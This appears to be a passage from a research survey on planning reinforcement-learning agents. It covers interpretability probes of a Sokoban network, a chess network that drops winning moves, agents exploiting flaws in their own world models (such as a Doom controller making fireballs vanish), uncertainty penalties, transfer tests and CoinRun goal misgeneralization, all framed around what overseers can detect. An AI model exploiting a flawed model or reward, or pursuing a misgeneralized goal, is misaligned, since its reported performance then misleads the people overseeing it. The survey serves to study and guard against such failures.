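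Researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then used trained vectors to edit a layer of the network, marking the short route with "never" and the start of the long route with the matching direction. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of the levels about the agent's own route and in 56% to 81% of those about a box's route. Random vectors of similar size worked in up to a third of cases, with large variation, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the agent take the long route.

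Similar edits also helped the agent. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels that it could not solve without waiting. Adding the right arrow near the mouth of the corridor let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder version of the test on a DRC agent they had trained themselves. They used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones, and tried to change a single step of the plan. Four of their probes show how far prediction and influence can come apart:

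| What the probe reads | Predictive score (F1, %) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended (%) | Same, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best case counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked, because the agent often kept its original course when the new direction would have jammed a box against a wall. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's next move, but editing either has little effect. An overseer who relied only on the first column would think she had found four parts of the plan, but only the push directions clearly control what happens.

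The two studies seem to disagree about the agent's own route because they tested it differently. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent at least 90% of the time, but they edited many squares at every step, in levels with two open routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and point out that the other squares still held the old plan. An intervention's success rate therefore depends heavily on what the researchers edit and where they test it. A failed edit is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may simply have changed too little.

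Probes have also explained behaviour that an outside observer would have trouble telling apart from a navigation error. DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles. At the start of a cycle, the plan was less accurate than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51%, against 68%), and during the cycle it improved about 60% faster per step. When they made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early cycles disappeared. Most of the circling apparently gives the network time to finish its plan.

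### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they no longer needed probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected all 96 by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, directly represent planned movement. One, for instance, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others hold plans for later, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square.

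To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing path channels also redirected the agent more reliably than earlier edits made through probes. The success rates were 86.3% and 82.5% for pushes, and 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's own moves. They attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, as well as to those that carry it.

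They could then trace how the network's weights build a route:

1. The input activates path channels on squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, pass the activation on to the next square. In the channel for "right", one kernel extends the route rightwards from the box, and another extends it leftwards from the target. Weaker kernels add turns.
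3. Walls produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase a dead end, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

The third step is a form of backtracking, and the team tested it by forcing the negative values to be positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall.

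The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent's choices must carry such information. In DRC, researchers can identify some of the weights that hold it, although no engineer built a world model into the network.

### A preference that differs from the reward

During training, DRC lost 0.1 points for every step, so the shorter of two routes to the same target earned more. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this penalty in the path channels and found that the activations do not reflect route length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because routes grow by a few squares at a time and a short one tends to connect the box to the target first, then suppress the others.

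The team tested an odd prediction of this explanation on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They edited the hidden state so that it already contained all but the last two squares of each route. The network chose the longer route, which scores about 0.6 points lower. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

Taufeeque and colleagues present DRC as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such systems could lead to goal misgeneralization. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that researchers can identify both DRC's planning process and its learned value function, which differs harmlessly from the reward.

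How much of this to accept depends on what counts as a value function. In 2024, several of the same researchers concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, after failing to find a representation of each plan's value. The later study found that directions compete at each square and that signals about targets and walls travel along the routes. This is a kind of evaluation, but it is more local than comparing complete plans.

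The example also shows only a mild case of a wrong goal. DRC still pushes boxes onto targets, as it was trained to, and only its way of choosing between routes departs from the reward. It took the long route only after researchers altered its hidden state, not in normal play. The result matters more for correcting an agent. In LeCun's architecture, an engineer who wanted shorter routes could raise the weight on a cost term. DRC has no such term, because its preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow.

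### The work of reading a plan

MuZero's program stores the search tree, so an auditor can find the plan without effort but still needs a way to decode the imagined states. The auditor also doesn't have to prove that the tree affects behaviour, because the program uses it to pick the action.

Researchers had to establish all of this about DRC by experiment. Bush and colleagues needed a good guess about what to probe for, thousands of labelled episodes and hundreds of specially built levels. Taufeeque and colleagues needed two studies and an inspection of every channel, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters. They still have no label for 21 of the channels, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the plan.

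Once the work is done, though, an overseer can read DRC's plan at a glance, as arrows on a board. Much of the work also carries over to similar networks. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote a program that labels channels automatically, and it found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting points. On the original network, the program's labels matched their handmade ones fairly well (an F1 score of 73.7%).

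DRC may be an unusually easy case, because its hidden state is laid out like the board and researchers knew that Sokoban depends mainly on where the boxes go. A delivery robot with no planner might spread its route over thousands of activations that aren't arranged like a street map, and its overseer would have to guess which concepts to probe for. A probe for the robot's destination also wouldn't reveal whether the robot chose a house because the customer lives there or because it has a porch light.

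### A chess network that drops the right move

Researchers have found cases in a chess network where look-ahead works correctly but does not determine the move. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a tree search, but the network plays strongly even with the search switched off. It learned by imitating the search's choices, much like the "compiled" skill in LeCun's proposal. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents future moves internally and that these representations affect the move it plays. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this finding to positions up to seven moves ahead, and also found that the network considers several lines of play and that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

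Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then used a method called the logit lens to examine which move the network favours at each stage of its calculation. The method takes the activations after one of the 15 layers, leaves out what the later layers would add, and feeds the result directly to the part of the network that outputs a move. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was a different move. After filtering for puzzles that seem to require look-ahead, there were 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

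The network also looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the winning side's next move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting a single connection that carries information about that later move made the network less likely to play the correct first move. In 97% of cases, the separate part of the network that predicts who will win rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

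The errors arose in the last layers, which favour safe play. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, often as part of a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved.

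The training objective did not cause these errors. When the team ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. The positions most likely never came up in training. Caution had worked well in ordinary games, and the network also played cautiously in positions where that was a mistake.

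This limits what an overseer can learn from reading a plan. Someone who found the winning sacrifice inside the network would confidently predict the wrong move. Explicit search has an advantage here. The full Leela engine also starts with the network's bias toward cautious moves, but with enough simulations it finds the correct move and plays it, because its program selects the move with the most visits. Without the search, the network has to learn the link between look-ahead and action, and Sandmann and colleagues show that this learned link can be unreliable.

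### Probing other agents

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of PacMan, and in a Sokoban player built from a different type of network. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same two steps, probing and then intervening, to language models. It concludes that planning is unlikely in one task, where the probes looked for an animal that the model was about to name.

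*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the method to driving, a case closer to the delivery robot. It probes a driving policy for its plan for its own car and its predictions about the vehicles around it, to try to link errors in one to errors in the other. If a car cut in front of a van, an engineer could use this to find out whether the policy had mispredicted the van or had predicted it correctly but planned badly. She could do this only for the kinds of road users she had thought to probe for.

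## Experiments on agents that exploit their own models

The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues does not establish how often an agent will find policies that its model ranks in the wrong order. In experiments without safeguards, agents have easily found such policies, and researchers have tested several ways to prevent this. Most of these agents learned a policy inside a world model and then acted without planning, as Dreamer does, so the results apply only partly to agents that plan when they act.

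### Fireballs that vanish

An early demonstration appears in *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They used a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and used them to train a recurrent network to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they call a dream, and tested it in the real game.

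In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed. This doesn't work in the real game. Unusually, the controller's inputs included the network's hidden state, so it could learn which movements pushed that state towards a future without fireballs.

The remedy was to make the dream more random. The network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the dream samples from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures:

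| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player making random moves survives for 210 steps on average in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with almost perfect dream scores. Choosing the temperature with the highest dream score would have meant choosing the worst controller for the real game.

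Randomness helped partly because it made the monsters shoot. A monster either fires or doesn't, and the network represents firing as a separate peak in its distribution. At a temperature of 0.1, the network never samples from that peak, so no fireballs appear whatever the player does, and the controller has nothing to dodge. At higher temperatures, fireballs appear and fly unpredictably, so a trick that needs one exact response from the network fails too often to be worth learning. Above 1.15, the dream became too hard, and the controller's score in the real game fell again.

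The top row of the table therefore mostly shows a broken model, in which any behaviour would have scored well. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of model exploitation, because the controller had to find the movements that made the fireballs disappear. The remedy also required access to the real game, since only the real scores showed that 1.15 was the best setting.

### Several models instead of one

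Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed exploitation during training. Their agents learned in repeated rounds to move simulated bodies. In each round, the agent collected experience in the true environment, trained a world model on it, and then improved its policy inside the model. When the agent used a single model to control a simulated swimmer, its predicted performance was rising by the end of each round while its real performance was falling.

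Testing the model on recordings it was not trained on would not have prevented this, because the policy moves towards situations that the recordings rarely cover.

Kurutach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of models on the same data, starting each from different random weights and showing it the data in a different order. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen model predicts what happens next. If one model wrongly predicts that the delivery robot can drive through a parked van, a different model may make the next prediction, so the policy cannot reliably exploit the error. Policy training also stops for the round once the policy improves in fewer than 70% of the models.

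Policies did better when trained with more models (1, 5, 10 or 20), most noticeably on harder tasks such as making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. How the models were combined also mattered. Using the average or median of their predictions did not stop the half-cheetah's performance from falling late in training, perhaps because this again produces one fixed model, with errors the policy can exploit.

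An ensemble offers less protection against mistakes that all its members share. If none of the recorded trips took place on ice, every model may predict that the robot can brake normally on a frozen street.

Kurutach and colleagues also tried ending each round according to the policy's real performance, but this did not give the best results, even though it should have been the ideal check. They explain that it was too cautious and left the agent with too little varied experience, so the model stayed poor. A policy that exploits the model and then fails in reality produces the data needed to correct the model. Such failures are harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous for a delivery robot in traffic.

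### Shorter imagined runs

Errors also accumulate over a simulated run, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limited this by starting from a state the agent had visited, simulating only k steps, and using a learned value function to estimate the reward after that. A delivery robot trained this way would simulate many short parts of trips, each starting somewhere it had been, and never a whole trip.

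They prove that the policy's true return can fall below the return estimated in this way by at most

2r_max · [ γᵏε_π / (1 − γ)² + kε_m / (1 − γ) ]

"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) bounds how far an agent's real return can fall below the return predicted when it runs its model for k steps from states it has already visited. The bound simplifies to 2r_max[γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m/(1−γ)], where γ is the discount factor, r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since the agent collected its data, and ε_m is the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. Longer runs reduce the first term, because more of the experience comes from the current policy, but they increase the second. With γ at 0.9 and ε_π at 0.1, the best length is 22 steps for a model error of 0.01 and 7 steps for 0.05. If the error is above 0.1, the bound is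 tightest when the agent doesn't use the model at all. Like the safe horizon calculated earlier, the best length shrinks as the model gets worse.

The bound supports using a model only if the model works reasonably well on states slightly outside its training data. Under worst-case assumptions about such states, the best number of model steps is always zero. Janner and colleagues measured how well the model did on these states and found that it worked reasonably well and improved with more data.

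On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gradually lengthening the runs from 1 step to 15 gave the best results. Fixing the length at one step kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps gave worse results, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. With short runs, the model's predicted returns correlated closely with the real ones on Hopper, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. However, the method also used an ensemble, so this result can't be attributed to short runs alone.

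*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later refined the idea by adapting the imagined runs to an estimate of where the model is reliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares short runs to using an economic model that is valid only locally.

### Would a perfect model remove the trouble?

If model errors are the reason to keep imagined runs short, a perfect model should allow long ones. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Its agents used imagined runs of 1 to 30 steps to improve a value function during training on five control tasks.

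With the learned model, runs longer than three to five steps mostly slowed learning, and at 30 steps the half-cheetah never learned its task. Longer runs generally helped with the true dynamics, but most of the gain came within the first five or ten steps, and two of the five tasks showed a slight decline at 30 steps.

A perfect model thus removed most of the harm from long runs but did not make them much more useful. It also would not stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in real robots that plan when they act, by predicting video of their own movements and searching for actions that would, for example, put an apple on a plate. The search could exploit inaccuracies in both the reward function and the model, which made performance inconsistent.

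### Penalties for unfamiliar situations

An agent that learns only from existing recordings never gets the chance to discover that its model was wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates how unsure the model is about taking action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts a reward of 8 for the usual road, with u = 0.5, and 12 for an underpass it has hardly ever used, with u = 3. If λ is 2, the penalized rewards are 7 and 6, and the robot takes the road.

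If λu is always large enough to cover the effect of the model's error, the penalized return cannot exceed the true return. Nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble gives for its own prediction, a stand-in they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual measure of uncertainty as disagreement among the models in the ensemble, which is meant to reflect missing data rather than randomness in the environment.

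In two of the MOPO tests, the recordings showed simulated animals learning to run forwards, but the new reward asked for something else. The comparison included a version of the method without the penalty and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method:

| Task | Model-free (SAC) | Model, no penalty | Model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah must jump while running | −3,588 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
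| Ant must run at a 30° angle | −966 | 14 | 2,531 |

The penalty also raised the score on 11 of 12 standard sets of recordings. The exception was a set of partly expert movements by a hopping robot, where the score was 24 with the penalty and 56 without it. A policy that copied the recordings scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data contain expert behaviour.

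*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead, ending the imagined run and giving the agent a large negative reward when the members of an ensemble disagree by more than a set amount. Without this safeguard, real performance on three of four tasks could drop after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the model. With the safeguard, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted return stayed close to the real one and never substantially exceeded it. Such a forecast is more useful to an overseer than one that is right on average, because a predicted return of 8 then means a real return of roughly 8 or more.

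Both methods can make an agent avoid good options because they are unfamiliar. A robot trained on recordings from one district might refuse to enter another, which is safe but not what the company wants.

### Replanning at every step

A planner can limit the damage from a bad prediction by carrying out only a small part of its plan before it observes the results and replans. At each step, the planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) takes five action sequences suggested by a learned policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

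Spieler and Behnke examined model exploitation on Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that the agent must swing upright. This version of the planner looked 15 steps ahead and had no uncertainty penalty. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning are the likely reasons.

This result is encouraging for planners, but the paper did not repeat the check with replanning switched off. The planner also searches very little. The main version of Dream-MPC uses 15 world-model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaces, and its plans stay close to the learned policy. The result may not hold for a planner that searches thousands of unusual plans, because it would have more chances to find an error in its model.

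Spieler and Behnke also looked for warning signs on a much harder task, making a simulated dog run. In episodes where five value networks disagreed more, the dog scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.80 under Dream-MPC and −0.93 when the policy acted without planning. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the value error, at 0.46 with planning and 0.68 without. These correlations use averages over whole episodes, so they do not show that an overseer could have stopped the dog before it fell.

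Penalizing uncertainty did not always help. When Spieler and Behnke added an uncertainty penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planner, its average score fell in all three groups of tasks. On one task, where a humanoid robot reaches for a point with its left hand, the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. An agent's uncertainty may still be a useful warning to a supervisor, even when penalizing it makes the agent perform worse.

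### Comparing the forecast with the result

An overseer can treat a gap between a planner's predicted and actual returns as a warning sign. In the Doom experiment, a controller survived 2,086 steps in its learned model of the game but 193 in the game itself, so an overseer comparing the two would have seen the gap on the first real test.

Smaller gaps between forecast and actual reward take more trials to detect. Suppose the delivery robot forecasts a reward of 9 per trip, and luck makes the actual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 2. A single trip that earns 8 is very weak evidence of a problem. Over 16 trips, the standard error of the average falls to 0.5, so an average of 8 is two standard errors below the forecast and worth investigating. Some shortfall is normal after a large search, so the overseer should look for a gap that is larger than usual for that planner or has started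 to grow.

The overseer also has to compare the reward the robot earns with the model's forecast before the penalty. The model predicted a reward of 12 for the underpass, which the penalty reduced to 6. If the robot takes the underpass anyway and earns 7, the model's error is 5, but an overseer who recorded only the penalized reward would think the trip went better than predicted.

This check happens after the robot has acted, which is acceptable when the mistake is a slow route but too late when the robot hits a cyclist. A planner that predicts recognizable states can give an earlier warning. If the plan showed a dry underpass and the camera shows water at the entrance, the robot can stop before it reaches the deep part. MuZero's imagined states are less useful for this because they do not reliably match its encoding of what it later sees, which leaves mainly the rewards to compare.

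Some failures leave no gap between what the planner predicts and what happens. In the vault example, the planner predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and the camera does. A robot with a badly written reward can likewise predict accurately how much reward it will get from the wrong behaviour. A small gap is evidence that the world model is accurate about the chosen plan, but it doesn't show that the result is desirable.

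### What a policy without a model can exploit

A model-free policy has no world model to exploit, but it can still exploit a faulty reward or errors in its training simulator. The Doom controller is a near-example of a model-free policy exploiting simulator errors. It trained in a learned simulator of the game and chose its moves without planning, but its inputs included the simulator's hidden state.

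A policy can also exploit its own value function. When a model-free agent learns only from recordings, its value function has to estimate the value of actions that nobody tried. Some of these estimates will be too high, and training pushes the policy towards those actions. Yu and colleagues say this is the general reason standard model-free methods do badly on fixed recordings, and it probably contributed to SAC's large negative scores in the table above. Several model-free methods use a remedy similar to the one for world models, keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. One of them scored 2,333 on the ant task, not far below MOPO's 2,531.

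A model-free agent that keeps its value function after training also gives an overseer a forecast to check. If a delivery robot assigns a value of 10 to a cancelled delivery and earns 0, the overseer can measure the error. But the overseer can't tell from that number whether the robot misjudged the street, the customer or the parcel. If the robot were a planner with readable predictions, the overseer could see which step went wrong.

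The MOPO experiments come closest to a fair comparison of the two kinds of agent. The version without the penalty trains its policy with SAC, so the main difference between the first two columns of the table is whether the agent also learned a world model. The agent with the model scored higher on both tasks. However, the experiments did not count how often each agent exploited an error, and none of the agents planned when acting.

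None of the experiments described here compares a planner with a model-free policy on the same task, with the same data and flawed reward, to measure how often each exploits an error and how soon an overseer notices. Such a test would also need to vary how far the planner searches, because the Acrobot result comes from a planner that hardly searches.

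## Experiments on transfer to new conditions and on wrong goals

Researchers have run a fairly close comparison of a planner and a model-free agent on transfer, which is how well an agent performs in conditions absent from its training. Transfer covers three kinds of change, and what a planner can reuse depends on the kind.

When a delivery robot moves to a new district, the layout changes but the traffic rules and the reward stay the same. The robot can keep its world model and reward predictor, as long as the model has learned how kerbs and crossings work in general and not just a map of the old streets. Snow changes the dynamics, so the robot can keep its reward predictor, but its forecasts of braking will be wrong until it collects data on snow. If the company starts paying for collecting returns instead of delivering parcels, the reward changes but the world model is still right. In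 principle the robot then needs only a new reward function, although a hybrid planner's policy prior and value function will still reflect the old one. A model-free policy has no separate parts to reuse, so it has to generalize from its training or be retrained.

### A planner and its model-free twin

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a version without its model-based parts. This version learned action values by Q-learning, a standard model-free method, but kept MuZero's network design and its way of reusing stored experience.

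They tested new layouts on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Some versions had an extra training task, such as reconstructing the screen or predicting their own later hidden states. A score of 1 is roughly the best possible:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
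| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, also learns a model but doesn't plan | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The same, also reconstructs the screen | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructs the screen | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also predicts its own hidden states | 0.79 | 0.64 |

MuZero beat its twin by 0.14 on new levels, but learning a model without planning was enough to gain 0.09 of that. When both agents also reconstructed the screen, planning added only 0.03. MuZero and plain Q-learning each kept about 70% of their training score on new levels, so the planner played better everywhere without losing a smaller share of its skill. (Planning here includes using search results during training, so the figures do not isolate search at the moment of choice.)

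Planning hurt performance in some games. On new levels of Fruitbot, MuZero scored 0.31 and Q-learning scored 0.69. In Chaser, MuZero scored 0.24, against 0.68 for the Q-learning agent that learned a model but did not search it. Anand and colleagues decoded MuZero's predictions in Chaser and found that within five steps they no longer gave the player's exact position. They attribute such failures to model errors that accumulate during planning. The Chaser score rose to 0.89 when the model was also trained to identify which future frames could follow from the current one.

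A world model also did not let MuZero learn a game's rules from a few levels. After training on 10 levels per game, it scored 0.73 on those levels and 0.07 on new ones. It scored 0.29 on new levels after training on 100, and 0.68 after training on unlimited levels.

Transfer to new rewards was tested in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm does tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded on unfamiliar ones 26.5% of the time without further practice, and Q-learning 6.8%. With 45 training tasks, the success rates were 17.7% and 10.8%. After practice on the new tasks, MuZero succeeded more often than Q-learning in the ten-task version (94.1% to 80.1%) but slightly less often in the larger one (76.7% to 78.1%). Reconstructing the screen, which had helped with new layouts, made little difference before practice.

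The planner did perform better, but its success rate of 26.5% is far below what the theory seems to predict when only the reward changes. Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons. The training data came mostly from behaviour suited to the old tasks, and MuZero's model may represent mainly what those tasks required. The agents also were not given the new reward function and had to discover the reward by trial. The experiment therefore does not test the case an overseer would care about most, in which an engineer edits a planner's objective directly.

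### A reward that changes in one place

A more direct test asks whether an agent applies one piece of news everywhere it matters. The design by van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, has two targets at opposite ends of an environment, worth 4 and 2. The agent first learns the whole task. The researchers then cut the first target's reward from 4 to 1 and start the agent only in a small area around that target, which it cannot leave. Finally they place it between the two targets. An agent with an accurate model should head straight for the second target, although it has never walked there since the change. (The design borrows from experiments that neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit.)

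Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much more training an agent needed before it reliably chose the second target. In a small gridworld, a planner that recalculated all its values from a simple model needed none, even when it had learned the model slowly. The model-free methods Sarsa and Q-learning scored the equivalent of about 14,900 and 39,500 lost training steps, respectively.

The kind of model mattered a great deal. A planner that predicted its position one step ahead lost about 1,700 steps, while a version that predicted five steps ahead from only the first action lost about 34,800, more than Sarsa. The position after five steps also depends on the other four actions, and for those the model's forecasts relied on the agent's old behaviour. An overseer who finds a world model in an agent should therefore check whether it takes every action as an input. If it doesn't, its forecasts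 may still reflect old behaviour.

MuZero performed between the extremes. On a version of Mountain Car, it lost about 2,200 steps at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. The result depended on how much random noise the researchers mixed into the policy prior at the start of each search. Raising the noise fraction from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the loss from about 5,900 steps to 2,200, but at 0.4 the loss rose to about 4,400, and from 0.6 upwards MuZero no longer learned the correct policy. Weakening the prior helps MuZero respond to a changed reward only up to a point, which fits the finding that its model makes larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

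Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to a yes-or-no question of whether the agent can reach nearly the best possible score under the new reward while seeing only the area where the reward changed. They tested PlaNet, which searches its model whenever it acts, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy inside its model. Neither agent adapted when controlling a simulated two-part arm from camera images.

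The cause was the stored experience that trains the world model. When the agents kept their old experience, they had more of it than new experience, and DreamerV2's reward predictor continued to overestimate the reward at the first target. When the researchers cleared the old experience, the predictor learned the new reward correctly but no longer predicted the rewards elsewhere correctly. PlaNet's reward predictions showed a similar pattern. Both agents' world models were therefore wrong somewhere, whether the researchers kept or cleared the old experience.

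A planner that fails this test can do worse than a model-free policy. In a gridworld, Sarsa kept walking to the first target and collected the reduced reward of 1. Two planners that had failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth between the targets and collected no reward. A supervisor might also find the planners harder to predict, since a robot that repeats an old route goes somewhere familiar.

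Wan and colleagues did find a method that passed, a modified version of an older algorithm called linear Dyna. It uses its model to update stored values in the background, and its simple features keep learning about one state from overwriting what was learned about others. An agent can therefore adapt without searching when it acts. Searching is not sufficient either, since PlaNet searches when it acts and still failed to adapt. The successful method had a model that stayed accurate for states the agent had not recently visited, and its planning updated the values of those states to reflect the change.

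A later remedy, from Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues' *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), deletes the agent's oldest memories only from the neighbourhood of each new one. This removes stale data about the changed target while keeping data about the rest of the environment. The method let a neural-network version of Dyna adapt and substantially improved PlaNet and DreamerV2. However, the agent has to learn which states are neighbours from random movement early in training, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that this movement may not cover enough of a more complicated environment.

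The tests are relevant to the example of the cancelled parcel. If a planning robot has to learn about the cancellation from experience, its reward predictor may be trained on that new information together with thousands of old deliveries that earned a reward. The experiments did not test having a dispatcher set the parcel's reward to 0 directly. PlaNet would be a good agent for that test because it has no value function that could preserve the old reward.

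### When the world itself behaves differently

Evidence on changed dynamics is more limited. The original local-change tests altered only the reward, and always by a fixed amount. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes two harder versions, one with random rewards and another in which the environment's transitions also change.

A world model can also fail to represent something new. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) moved world models trained on 500 levels of CoinRun, a Procgen game, to more difficult levels. In pictures reconstructed from the models' internal states, the standard models left out the new enemies, while the paper's own method included them. An overseer reading a plan made with one of the standard models would see a clear path where the game had an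 enemy. She could catch the omission by comparing the reconstructed picture with the real one, a check that isn't available with a model-free policy.

Agents such as Dreamer, which use a model only in training, have less protection against unfamiliar conditions. Hamrick and colleagues observe in *On the role of planning* that such agents share the brittleness of model-free methods in those conditions.

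### Running past the coin

In all these tests, an agent that does badly in new conditions seems to lack knowledge or skill. But an agent can also keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration, in CoinRun, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

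Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find it anywhere. Their original agent, trained with the coin always at the end, scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible.

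Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of wrong goals. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, before opening the last chest, it often went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

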